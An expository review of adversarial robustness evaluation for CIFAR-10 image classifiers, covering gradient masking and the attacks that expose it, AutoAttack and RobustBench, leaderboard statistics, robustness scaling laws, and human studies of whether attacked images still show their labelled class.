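Even with a perfect test set, a robust accuracy score can be too high if the attack used to measure it is weak. Defensive distillation scored well because it left attacks without a gradient to follow, and by 2018 many other defences had failed for similar reasons. Testing has improved a lot since then. New attacks have hardly lowered the scores for ordinary adversarially trained networks since 2020, but scores for more unusual designs still fall under attacks written for them.

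### How a defence can hide its gradients

Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the images that fool the network. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design necessarily causes gradient masking. It describes three ways this happens and an attack for each.

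Some defences include a step with no useful gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying the picture. Values of 99, 100 and 101 all become 96, so a tiny change to the pixel has no effect and the gradient is zero. But an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8 can still raise 100 to 108, which the defence rounds to 112 instead of 96. The classifier then receives a change of 16, twice the attacker's limit.

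To attack such a defence, Athalye and colleagues run the picture through the real rounding step, but calculate the gradient as if that step did nothing. If $g$ is the rounding step, $f$ is the classifier and $\hat{x}$ is the current picture, the approximation is

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

Each gradient in Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) is slightly wrong, but over many steps the errors matter little and the attack still finds an image that fools the network.

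Other defences are random. They might shift or resize each picture by a random amount, so that a gradient computed for one shift is wrong for the next. If $f(x, r)$ is the classifier's output for picture $x$ and random draw $r$, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws $r_1, \dots, r_n$:

$$\text{average gradient} = \frac{\nabla_x f(x, r_1) + \dots + \nabla_x f(x, r_n)}{n}.$$

This is called Expectation over Transformation.

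Finally, some defences process a picture in a long loop before classifying it, for instance by repeatedly adjusting it to look more like a training photograph. The gradient has to pass back through every round. If each of 100 rounds shrinks the gradient by a fifth, only about two ten-billionths of it remains. Athalye and colleagues avoid passing the gradient through the loop by searching only among pictures that the loop would leave unchanged.

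### The defences that fell

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), all claimed to be robust against attackers who know the whole model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and their new attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partially.

Six of the nine defences used CIFAR-10. At a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255, the robust accuracy of four of them fell to 0%, 0%, 5% and 9%. One of the defences at 0% and the one at 9% had also been proposed in combination with adversarial training, but these figures are for the defences alone. The other two CIFAR-10 defences were forms of adversarial training and did not rely on obfuscated gradients. The one from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* kept 47%, and the other kept 15% at about half the budget.

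Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- An attack without access to the model's parameters does better than one with full access.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some pictures.
- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial pictures that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not help the attacker.

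Each of these suggests that the gradient attack is performing badly, since a good one should do at least as well as an attack with fewer advantages. Researchers then began to treat the list as a test for defences to pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that a defence that shows none of the five signs may still be masking its gradients. Athalye and colleagues had said when they published the list that it did not cover every case.

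The next large re-test was more discouraging because the defenders had been more careful. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that almost no defence papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most of the defences gave no extra robustness. In all but one case, the developers acknowledged that the attacks worked.

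The new attacks used only well-known techniques. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the defenders had often copied an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence without tailoring it to their own defence. Others had maximised a loss that did not measure success properly, so even the image with the highest loss could have been one that the model still labelled correctly.

One of the thirteen is a k-winners-take-all network, in which each layer keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the image changes which outputs are kept, so the network's answer changes abruptly and its gradient is useless to an attacker. The inventors intended this effect and reported a robust accuracy of 52.4% on CIFAR-10, but Croce and colleagues measured 18.50% with AutoAttack. When they ran one of AutoAttack's four attacks, which uses no gradients, from 30 random starting points,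 accuracy fell to 7.40%.

Combining this design with adversarial training made matters worse. RobustBench cites an adaptive attack that reduced an adversarially trained k-winners-take-all ResNet-18 to 0.16% robust accuracy. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, measured 44.28% for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 without k-winners-take-all. The two networks came from different laboratories, but that can hardly explain a gap of 44 points. Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in several combined defences. Adversarial training works only if the attack used during training finds images that fool the network, and that attack also fails when the network's gradients are useless.

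Peer review did not prevent such claims. RobustBench lists two defences published at major conferences in 2019 and 2020 with robust accuracies of 0.28% and 0.26%, about the same as an undefended network.

### Why adversarial training held up

The network from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* is the best-known defense to have held up against stronger attacks. Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained it on PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255, which became the usual CIFAR-10 setting. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues measured its robust accuracy at 47% and concluded that their attacks did not contradict the paper's claims. Under AutoAttack, its robust accuracy is now 44.04%. Better attacks have therefore lowered its score by about three points, compared with 45 for k-winners-take-all.

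Croce and colleagues report that the best attack on this network beats the second best by only 0.03 points, or three pictures, and the second beats the third by 0.04 points, or four pictures. If strong attacks of different designs all reach nearly the same score, the true robust accuracy is probably not far below it, although all of them could be missing the same vulnerable pictures.

Madry and colleagues also found that large networks gain more from adversarial training. An ordinary classifier has to label each training picture correctly, whereas a robust one has to label correctly every version within the budget, and this requires a more complicated boundary between the classes. Later results show the size of the effect. Sven Gowal and colleagues trained three networks with the same 100 million extra synthetic pictures. RobustBench gives the smallest, a ResNet-18, a robust accuracy of 58.50%.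 A WideResNet-28-10, with 36 million parameters, reaches 63.38%, and a WideResNet-70-16, with 267 million, reaches 66.10%. (A WideResNet is a convolutional network with many filters in each layer. The first number is its depth and the second its width.)

A larger network can therefore outrank a better training method.

### AutoAttack, attack by attack

PGD alone would be a weak test of a network trained to resist it. A defender could also make PGD fail, even by accident, by choosing a poor step size. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein designed AutoAttack in 2020 to avoid both problems. It runs four different attacks in sequence and has no settings for the defender to choose.

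The attack begins with a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It changes the image to raise the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss. This works on most networks, but not on very confident ones, whose loss can be so close to zero that the gradient disappears.

The next attack is the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. Logits are a network's raw scores for the classes. If $z_y$ is the score of the right class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores, the loss is

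$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

The loss is negative when the right class has the highest score and positive when another class scores higher. Suppose the right class scores 9 and the next two score 4 and 2. The loss is then −5/7, or about −0.71. If a defence multiplies all the scores by 100, much as defensive distillation did, the loss stays the same, so this attack still has a usable gradient.

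The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that moves a picture into a chosen wrong class, and it succeeds if that change fits within the budget. The first two attacks try to maximize the loss while staying within the budget throughout, so FAB can sometimes fool the model on pictures where they fail.

The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to square patches of the picture and keeps those that push the model closer to a mistake. It is usually weaker than a gradient attack, so if it fools the model on many pictures where the first three failed, the defence is probably masking its gradients.

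Each attack runs only on pictures that the earlier attacks failed on, and a picture counts as robustly classified only if all four fail. This is stricter than averaging the model's accuracy across attacks. If two attacks each fool a model on 40% of the pictures, but on different ones, the average robust accuracy is 60%, while an attacker who can try both leaves the model with only 20%. Croce and colleagues note that an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, was criticized for reporting such averages.

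Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. According to the summary of their results in *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, often by more than ten points. The size of the drop also differed between models, which can change their ranking.

A recent comparison shows that the choice of attack can still change how defenses rank. Gonçalves and colleagues added small modules to an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Their own module raised robust accuracy by 9.5 points against PGD with 20 steps, but by only 3.0 against AutoAttack. Two older modules raised it by 0.9 and 2.2 points against PGD but lowered it by 0.9 and 0.6 against AutoAttack, so testing with PGD alone would have made them look like improvements.

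### What RobustBench refuses to rank

Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. RobustBench depends on an automatic test, but its maintainers accept most of this objection and respond by limiting which models they rank. They write on the RobustBench home page that adaptive evaluations are valuable but slow and impossible to standardise, and that a standard attack can be accurate for a restricted set of models.

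Croce and colleagues exclude three types of model:

- Models whose gradients are generally zero, for example because they round their inputs. Attackers then need either a gradient-free method, which is usually weaker, or a version of BPDA made for that model. Croce and colleagues knew of no competitive defence that relied on this alone.
- Models that make random choices when they classify. Averaging over draws often works but isn't always enough. The same picture may also get different labels on different runs, so robust accuracy needs a different definition.
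- Models that run an optimisation loop on each test picture. Computing gradients through the loop is difficult or very expensive, and researchers usually have to write a special loss for each defence.

These rules exclude some legitimate work. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness and that some methods use it to prove guarantees, which is impossible with an attack. They also say that the restrictions may bias the leaderboard and that they will relax them if reliable standard tests appear. A defence's absence from the leaderboard therefore doesn't mean that it is weak.

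Later results suggest the caution was justified. Diffusion-based purification, a popular defence, adds noise to a picture and uses an image generator to clean it before classification. The process is random and hard to differentiate. Talluri describes work from 2025 in which this defence collapsed once the attackers computed its gradients correctly and sampled its randomness properly. Earlier evaluations had used incorrect gradients and often only one random draw. Talluri is an independent author summarising other people's papers, but the result fits what happened to random defences in 2018.

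### Where AutoAttack still overstates robustness

AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of models on the leaderboard. After the k-winners-take-all case, Croce and colleagues added a warning that appears when Square Attack lowers the score more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result. RobustBench also shows the lowest score that any attack has achieved against each model, and ranks models by it. This score differs most from the AutoAttack score for defences that add a new component to an already robust network.

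| Original network and addition | Original network, lowest known score | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, lowest known score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson's network with MeanSparse | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Peng's network with MeanSparse | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Rebuffi's network with a neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse removes small variations in a network's internal features, and a neural ODE processes features by solving a differential equation. When measured with AutoAttack, these additions raised the networks' robust accuracy by 1.0 to 4.7 points. Under stronger attacks, all three combined models score lower than the original networks. These attacks used standard methods. For MeanSparse, they were AutoAttack's own PGD variants with BPDA, and for the neural ODE, they reused adversarial images made against the original network. The same happens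 on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, where a model with MeanSparse appears to gain 2.1 points but scores 0.4 points below the original network under stronger attack.

A two-point error in measuring the robust accuracy of an addition to a network matters a great deal at the top of the leaderboard. MeanSparse added to Bartoldson's network would rank first if models were ranked by AutoAttack alone.

Scores for plain adversarially trained networks have been much more stable. A copy of RobustBench's home page from around the end of 2020 lists more than forty defended models. On the April 2026 leaderboard, all of them except k-winners-take-all still had the same score to within 0.1 points. Outsiders could submit better attacks throughout that time, though few may have tried to attack the older models. The stability therefore doesn't prove that the scores are correct, but it is a much better record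 than defences had before 2020.

A few doubts remain even about standard methods. Talluri cites a study that found TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under certain settings. He also cites an attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models, but doesn't say by how much. If the differences are a few hundredths of a point, as between the best attacks on Madry's network, they hardly affect the ranking.

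### What raised the leading scores

RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 44.04% for Madry's 2017 network and 73.71% for the leading network, from Brian Bartoldson and colleagues in 2024. In the years between, Yair Carmon and colleagues reached 59.53% in 2019, Gowal and colleagues 66.11% in 2021, Zekai Wang and colleagues 70.69% in 2023, and ShengYun Peng and colleagues 71.07% later that year. Gowal's result was the best at the time for a network trained without outside photographs, though a network trained with them had reached 66.56% a few months earlier.

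Over this history, the networks also became larger and trained for longer on far more pictures, so the progress may not come from better defence methods alone. Comparisons that change one thing at a time are more informative. The table takes its figures from RobustBench and from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 AAAI paper by Wu, Song and colleagues that lists the training settings of several leading models. An epoch normally means training on as many pictures as the training set holds.

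| What changed | What stayed the same | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training method, 2018 to 2022 | WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 pictures only | 44.04% to 58.04% |
| Outside photographs added | WideResNet-70-16, same 2020 paper | 57.14% to 65.87% |
| Better image generator, half as many synthetic pictures | WideResNet-70-16, 2,000 epochs | 66.10% to 70.69% |
| Network structure | Size, synthetic pictures, 2,000 epochs | 70.69% to 71.07% |
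| Five times as many epochs | ViT-L/2, a large vision transformer, same pictures | 72.17% to 74.97% |

Better training methods account for 14 points on the same architecture and the same 50,000 images. The later network may also have trained for longer, but its score still shows that training methods improved. That progress has since slowed. The highest score on the leaderboard without outside or synthetic images is 58.09%, so more than 15 points of the lead now held by Bartoldson's network depend on extra data, size and computation.

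Extra data helps so much because a robust classifier overfits easily. It can learn to resist attacks on its training pictures without learning to resist attacks on new ones. Carmon and colleagues eased this problem by adding more photographs from Tiny Images. After 2021 the leading groups mostly used synthetic pictures from generative models trained on CIFAR-10's own training set. RobustBench doesn't count synthetic pictures as extra data, but notes their use beside the entry.

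The quality of the synthetic pictures matters more than their number. Gowal and colleagues used 100 million and Wang and colleagues used 50 million, yet Wang's network is 4.6 points more robust at the same size and number of epochs. Wang's group used a better diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise. Other training details may have differed too, so the better generator may not explain the whole difference.

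Wu and colleagues varied the share of synthetic pictures used to train the same vision transformer for 1,000 epochs, then tested it with 40 steps of PGD. Its robust accuracy was 56.9% with only real pictures, 73.8% with 90% synthetic pictures, and 73.6% with only synthetic pictures. Transformers need unusually large amounts of data, so a convolutional network would probably gain less than these 17 points. Even so, the synthetic pictures were almost a complete replacement for the photographs the generator had learned from.

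Bartoldson's lead is harder to explain because his group changed several things at once. According to Wu and colleagues, Bartoldson's group used 300 million higher-quality synthetic images, a somewhat larger network, and 10,000 epochs instead of Wang's 2,000. Their model scored 3.0 points higher than Wang's. Wu and colleagues gained 2.8 points from the same increase in epochs alone, so longer training could account for much of Bartoldson's improvement, though the two types of network may respond differently.

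Few laboratories can repeat the training runs behind the highest robust accuracy scores. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* puts the training of Bartoldson's network at more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, nearly three million times what Jordan needed for 94% clean accuracy. A new method tested on a small network may score lower than an older method trained at this scale. A fair ranking of methods compares models with the same size, data and training time, so the leading model is seldom the right comparison.

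### Claims above the official record

The April 2026 leaderboard ranks Bartoldson's 73.71% first, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still described that network as first in June 2026, although two published results are higher.

The more credible result comes from Wu and colleagues, whose largest vision transformer reached 74.97% under AutoAttack (74.94% in one of their tables) with 95.76% clean accuracy. Vision transformers divide a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate, instead of sliding filters across it. AutoAttack should be a suitable test for them because they have usable gradients and make no random choices at test time. RobustBench doesn't list the model, so the figure hasn't had the check that listed models receive, but nothing in the design gives a particular reason to doubt it.

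Wu and colleagues present this as a gain of 3.9 points over Peng's network and as evidence that transformers are better than WideResNets. Much of the gain comes from longer training. After 2,000 epochs, the same number as Peng's network, their large transformer was only 1.1 points ahead. A smaller transformer makes a better case for the architecture because it matched Peng's network with a third as many parameters, scoring 71.31% after 2,000 epochs.

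*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* reports the other result, 76.4%, for a new final stage added to Bartoldson's network. This stage compares an image's features with typical features for each class, which it computes partly from the other images in the same batch. Kai Wang, who wrote the paper, admits that the design obfuscates gradients. In preliminary experiments, a version that relied only on the current batch had no genuine robustness.

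Wang therefore attacks the original network and a smoothed version of the new one, tries the resulting images on the real model, and then runs Square Attack. This is more careful than AutoAttack alone, and it includes the kind of attack that exposed the neural ODE. But like MeanSparse and the neural ODE, the design is an addition to a robust network, and the apparent gains from those two later turned out to be losses. Since only Wang's own attacks support the 76.4%, it shouldn't yet count as a record.

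He also reduced the computation the test needs by using a fixed quarter of the test images, 40 steps instead of 100, and no FAB. He estimates that these changes make his scores about half a point higher than RobustBench's. Bartoldson's network scores 74.1% in this test. Readers can compare his figures with each other, but not directly with the leaderboard.

Several leaderboard entries use a budget of 0.031 (about 7.9/255) instead of 8/255, which slightly favours them.

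### How much of a gap is chance

A weak attack can only make a score too high. Chance can move it in either direction, because a different set of 10,000 pictures would have contained a few more or fewer hard ones. If $p$ is a model's robust accuracy and $n$ the number of test pictures, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

An accuracy of 73.71% on 10,000 pictures has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. Two standard errors on either side give a range of about 72.8% to 74.6%. On the 2,500 pictures in Kai Wang's test, the standard error doubles to 0.88 points, and the range becomes about 72.0% to 75.5%.

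Peng's network scores 0.38 points higher than Zekai Wang's, a difference of 38 images out of 10,000. If the two groups had used separate test sets, the difference would have a standard error of 0.64 points, so a gap of 0.38 would be very weak evidence that Peng's network is more robust.

They used the same pictures, however, which makes the comparison more precise. Most pictures are easy for both networks or too hard for both. Replacing one that defeats both with one that defeats neither raises both scores equally and leaves the gap unchanged. Only the pictures on which the networks disagree affect the comparison. If $b$ is the share that only Peng's network withstands and $c$ the share that only Wang's does, the gap is $b - c$ and its standard error is

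$$\sqrt{\frac{(b+c)-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

If exactly one of the two networks is right on 10% of the pictures, the standard error is 0.32 points and the gap is about 1.2 standard errors. At 5%, the standard error is 0.22 points and the gap is about 1.7 standard errors. By the usual standard of about two standard errors, the gap would be convincing only if that share were below about 3.8%, or 376 pictures. Peng's network would then be right on roughly 207 of those pictures and the other network on 169.

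Two separately trained networks that each fail on almost 30% of the pictures could easily disagree more often than that. Training adds further uncertainty, because a second run of either method would give a slightly different network. If robust accuracy varied between runs by 0.14 points, as clean accuracy does in Jordan's example, the difference between two single runs would vary by about 0.2 points from this alone. So a 0.38-point lead between two single models is not good evidence that Peng's architecture is better. Consistent gains over several network sizes and repeated runs would be more persuasive.

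This kind of error is too small to explain the larger gaps. Bartoldson's lead over Peng is 2.64 points, which is more than four standard errors even when the calculation ignores that both networks were tested on the same images. The 1.26 points between Wu's transformer and Bartoldson's network are about two standard errors by that cautious calculation, and four if the networks disagree on 10% of the images. For published models, anyone can measure the disagreement by running AutoAttack on both and counting the images on which only one withstands the attack.

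## Whether attacked images still show their labelled class

The leading network on RobustBench scores 73.71%, failing on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Several hundred of those attacked images probably no longer show their labelled class. The main evidence for this estimate is a small study by Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the network.

### A predicted ceiling near 90%

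The team first asked whether CIFAR-10 remains unsolved only because nobody has trained a large enough network for long enough. They fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from its size and its training data:

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.23}} + E$$

The loss $L$ combines performance on clean and attacked test images. $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and training set grow, but $E$ stays constant.

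Almost all the training pictures were synthetic, so $B$ and $E$ depend on how realistic those pictures were. The team measured realism with FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures. Lower scores are better, and 0 would mean a perfect match.

$$B = 9.89\,(1+\text{FID})^{-0.28} \qquad\qquad E = 0.48\,(1+\text{FID})^{0.16}$$

The team found the constants by training eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million pictures from their best generator. They then kept those constants fixed and used three other sets of synthetic pictures to find the exponents for quality. The resulting formula accurately predicted the losses for two further sets. It fitted poorly when they included their least realistic pictures, so they also tried a more complicated formula that could account for them.

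Their best network shows how the terms compare. It has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million synthetic pictures with an average FID of about 1.75, so the formula gives

$$L \approx 0.059 + 0.074 + 0.564 \approx 0.70.$$

A larger network could remove at most the first term, 0.059, and more images could remove at most the second, 0.074. Perfect synthetic images would lower the last term to 0.48, its minimum under the formula.

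A straight line fitted to the same experiments converts loss into robust accuracy:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

For the best network, this gives about 73%, close to its actual score. Using the loss that would remain with unlimited network size and data gives the ceiling, which the table shows for perfect images and for images from PFGM++, one of the team's best generators.

| Synthetic pictures | Ceiling, main formula | Ceiling, more complicated formula |
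|---|---|---|
| Perfect, FID 0 | 89.8% | 86.8% |
| PFGM++, FID 1.76 | 83.8% | 84.5% |

These accuracies are for a 40-step PGD attack, which usually gives scores about a point higher than AutoAttack.

Even with perfect images, the team estimates that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as their best network used. This would take 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time about 3,000 years. The published constants imply that the most efficient network for that budget would have nearly 3 trillion parameters, train on about 45 trillion images and reach about 89%.

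The estimate of 10³⁰ operations is so large mainly because progress is very slow near a ceiling. The same formula already gives 86% with 10²⁵ operations, a hundred-thousandth as many. A small error in the ceiling or in the human target would therefore change the estimate by several powers of ten.

The formula was useful within the range of the experiments. It indicated that the previous record holder, Zekai Wang's network, was too large for the amount of data it trained on. The team then trained a network less than a third of that size using the same amount of computation, and it reached 71.59% robust accuracy, compared with 70.69% for Wang's.

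The ceiling is much less certain, because the formula's shape partly produces it. Any formula with a constant term predicts that progress will stop somewhere. The team also fitted a simpler law, without such a term, to the same experiments. For PFGM++ pictures, it predicts a loss of 0.50 after 10²⁵ operations, which is below the 0.56 that the main formula gives as the limit for any network trained on those pictures.

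A ceiling near 90% is a long extrapolation, because no network in the study scored much above 75% and nobody has a generator with an FID of 0. All the networks were also WideResNets. Wu and colleagues' smaller vision transformer matched a convolutional network three times its size, which suggests that the law's constants would differ for other designs. The law is good evidence that making WideResNets larger is an inefficient way to gain robustness, but weak evidence about the best score any classifier could reach.

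### What people saw in the attacked images

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer showed their labelled class, because a classifier could get those images right only by luck. To check this, three members of the team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts pictures, labelled the attacked versions of the 2,629 images that the best network had missed. For each image, they chose one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people also labelled the originals.

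On average the people got about 1,675 of the attacked images right, or 64%. GPT-4 got 1,160, or 44%. To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, the team assumed that people would correctly label the other 7,371 images, which the network had got right:

$$\frac{7{,}371 + 1{,}675}{10{,}000} \approx 90.46\%$$

An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters named its labelled class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

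For 39% of the invalid images, or about 284, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The team calls these images deceptive. In one, a cat had come to look like a bird, and in another, a horse looked like a dog. The remaining invalid images were ambiguous and showed no clear object.

Leaving out the invalid images, as the team proposes, raises the network's score to

$$\frac{7{,}371}{10{,}000 - 727} = 79.49\%.$$

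The corrected figure is a better estimate of how often the network fails on pictures that people can still recognise. The correction does not bring the network closer to human performance, because the estimate for people also rises, from 90.46% to 96.46%. The network is 16.8 points behind people before the correction and 17.0 points behind afterwards.

Most of the network's failures also remain failures. Even by this count, 72% of the images it missed still showed their labelled class.

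### How far the count can be trusted

The number of images is large enough, but three people from the network's team cannot represent people in general. They already knew CIFAR-10, and they worked on a web page that showed an attacked picture, then its original, and kept a running score of their accuracy and agreement with the network. This feedback could have taught them what attacked pictures look like. Outsiders might have recognised fewer images, or a larger group might have found the labelled class in some that these three missed.

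Some of the images were hard to classify before anyone attacked them. The network's clean accuracy is 93.68%, so it mislabels 632 of the 2,629 images without any attack. The people were about 25 points more accurate on the originals than on the attacked versions, which puts them at roughly 89%. They therefore missed about 300 of the 2,629 originals, because of a doubtful label, a blurry picture or their own mistake. The attack accounts for their other 650 or so errors, which make up about 6.6 points of the 9.5-point shortfall from a perfect score. Bartoldson's team did not subtract the errors people made on the originals when deciding which images were invalid.

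The assumption about the other 7,371 images overestimates human accuracy, and the team describes its human figures as upper bounds. If people mislabel about 6% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, as Karpathy's informal test suggests, they would mislabel about 600 in the whole test set. About 300 of those would be among the 7,371, which would lower the human estimate from 90.5% to about 87.5%.

The close match between the human estimate of 90.46% and the predicted ceiling of 89.8% is partly luck. The team takes it as support for both numbers, but reasonable changes to either would move it by about three points. The two figures also apply to different attacks. People saw images made to fool a network with 73.71% robust accuracy, while the ceiling is for a hypothetical network of unlimited size. An attack on that network would have to produce different images, which people might find harder or easier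 to classify.

This dependence on the attacked network also makes it difficult to use one list of invalid images for everybody. All 727 come from a single network's failures, so removing them can only raise that network's score. Suppose another network also scores 73.71% but withstands attacks on 400 of the 727. Removing them takes away 400 of its successes, and its score becomes

$$\frac{7{,}371 - 400}{9{,}273} = 75.2\%.$$

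Two networks that had tied would now be 4.3 points apart, only because the list came from one of them. A fair correction needs people to look at each network's own attacked images, which would be slow and expensive for a public leaderboard.

Adversarial training could have the same problem. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that looked like either a horse or a dog after the ten-step PGD attack used in training. A network trained on such a picture learns to label it "horse", though many people would call it a dog. The researchers present this as a preliminary result and don't say how often it happens.

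### Changing what people see in larger pictures

Larger photographs provide better evidence that small changes can alter what people see. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) recruited 119 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then chose one of nine animal categories, such as dog, frog or crab.

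The researchers changed 224-by-224-pixel pictures by an ℓ2 norm of up to 30. People still named the right animal when an ordinary network was used to compute the changes, but about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original picture when an adversarially trained network was used. The researchers could also aim for a particular animal, which people chose about 60% of the time at the same limit, compared with 11% for random guessing.

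This supports the claim that attacks on robust networks are more likely to produce invalid images. If a network ignores faint, noise-like changes, the attacker has to alter something more meaningful, such as an edge or a texture, which people also respond to. But the effect doesn't grow steadily with the size of the changes used in training. Attacks on a network trained on changes of length 3 misled people more than attacks on networks trained on lengths of 1 or 10.

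If attacks on the most robust networks do produce the most invalid images, robust accuracy understates those networks' lead over weaker ones. This error would mostly affect the size of the gaps between strong and weak networks. It would reverse the ranking of two networks only if they had similar scores but failed in different ways.

These experiments used a larger budget than is usual on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over 150,528 colour values, an ℓ2 length of 30 moves each value by about 20 steps out of 255, compared with at most 8 in the standard CIFAR-10 attack. But with the most effective network, people already chose the intended animal in more than 10% of their answers at a length of 9, or about 6 steps per value. The comparison with an ℓ∞ limit is only rough, because an ℓ2 attack can concentrate its changes on the most useful parts of a picture.

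The short viewing time is a smaller concern, because Gaziv and colleagues found about the same disruption at viewing times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds, and Bartoldson's raters worked at their own pace.

### Later tests on people

No one seems to have published a repeat of the CIFAR-10 study with more people or other networks. Two later papers address closely related questions in different ways.

In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) defends his own method, which combines predictions from many layers of a network given each picture at several resolutions. Other researchers had reported breaking it, but an error in their code let the changes to each picture add up over 20 rounds, to as much as 160/255. Fort ran new attacks that stayed within 8/255 and found that the successful ones "not infrequently" also changed what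 people saw in the picture.

Fort showed two of the attacked pictures to a lecture audience, with a short list of classes to choose from. Most people called the house a road and the sea a mountain, as the model did. This shows that deceptive images within 8/255 are not limited to one WideResNet. It doesn't show how common they are, because he chose the two pictures himself and the short list made the wrong answer easier to give.

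A more careful experiment suggests that robust networks still classify images differently from people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, one classifier would label a picture a lion and the other a golden retriever. Sixty participants then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

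Each of the four classifiers agreed with the participants between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be about 50%, because each picture was made so that two classifiers gave opposite answers, and each participant therefore agreed with exactly one of them. The small differences between the rates suggest that none of the four was clearly closer to human judgment than the others. The participants mostly agreed among themselves, and the majority answer of the others predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time.

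The 17 other robust classifiers provide more informative results because the researchers had not used them to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

Reznik and colleagues did not limit the size of any change, so their results cannot confirm or correct the count of 727. The results are, however, evidence against the explanation that people would make the same mistakes as a robust network. This is consistent with the CIFAR-10 study, in which people could still recognise most of the images that the network misclassified.

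They also describe an earlier experiment in which researchers made pictures that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and an adversarially trained one classified differently. People tended to agree with the adversarially trained network. When the pictures were made to split two adversarially trained networks, people often couldn't recognise them as anything. Adversarial training seems to bring a network's classifications closer to people's, but not to make them identical.

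### Why well-separated classes don't settle the question

One published result seems to contradict the idea of invalid images. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far each CIFAR-10 picture is from the nearest training picture of a different class. In the ℓ∞ norm, the smallest distance between training pictures of different classes was 0.212 (about 54 steps out of 255), and the smallest between a test picture and a training picture of a different class was 0.220 (about 56 steps). An attack at 8/255 moves a picture by at most 8 steps, which is far too little to turn any test picture into a training picture of another class.

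They then prove that classes separated in this way allow a perfect robust classifier. Suppose that pictures from different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, and let the classifier choose the class that contains the nearest picture. If an attacker moves a cat by at most $r$, the result is still within $r$ of a cat. Its distance from any picture of another class is at least

$$2r - r = r,$$

so no other class is nearer. With a separation of 0.212, $r$ is about 27 steps, more than three times the usual budget.

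Yang's team also trained a network with access to the test images, to check that a real network could do this. It reached 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy under their attack. Because the test images were used in training, these figures don't measure performance on new pictures, but they show that a network can give the official label to almost every altered test image the attack finds.

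The formal robustness score does not rule out a perfect result, so the abstract by Bartoldson's team is wrong to call perfect robustness "impossible". A network can learn to label every version of a certain picture a horse, including versions that look like a dog. A network that answers as people do would miss a perfect score, because people would not call those versions a horse.

Separation also cannot show that attacked images keep their class, because it compares only images in the dataset, and an attacked image is a new one. A change much smaller than the distance between two images of different classes could still move one of them out of its class, just as two towns can be 54 kilometres apart while the border between their countries runs five kilometres from one of them.

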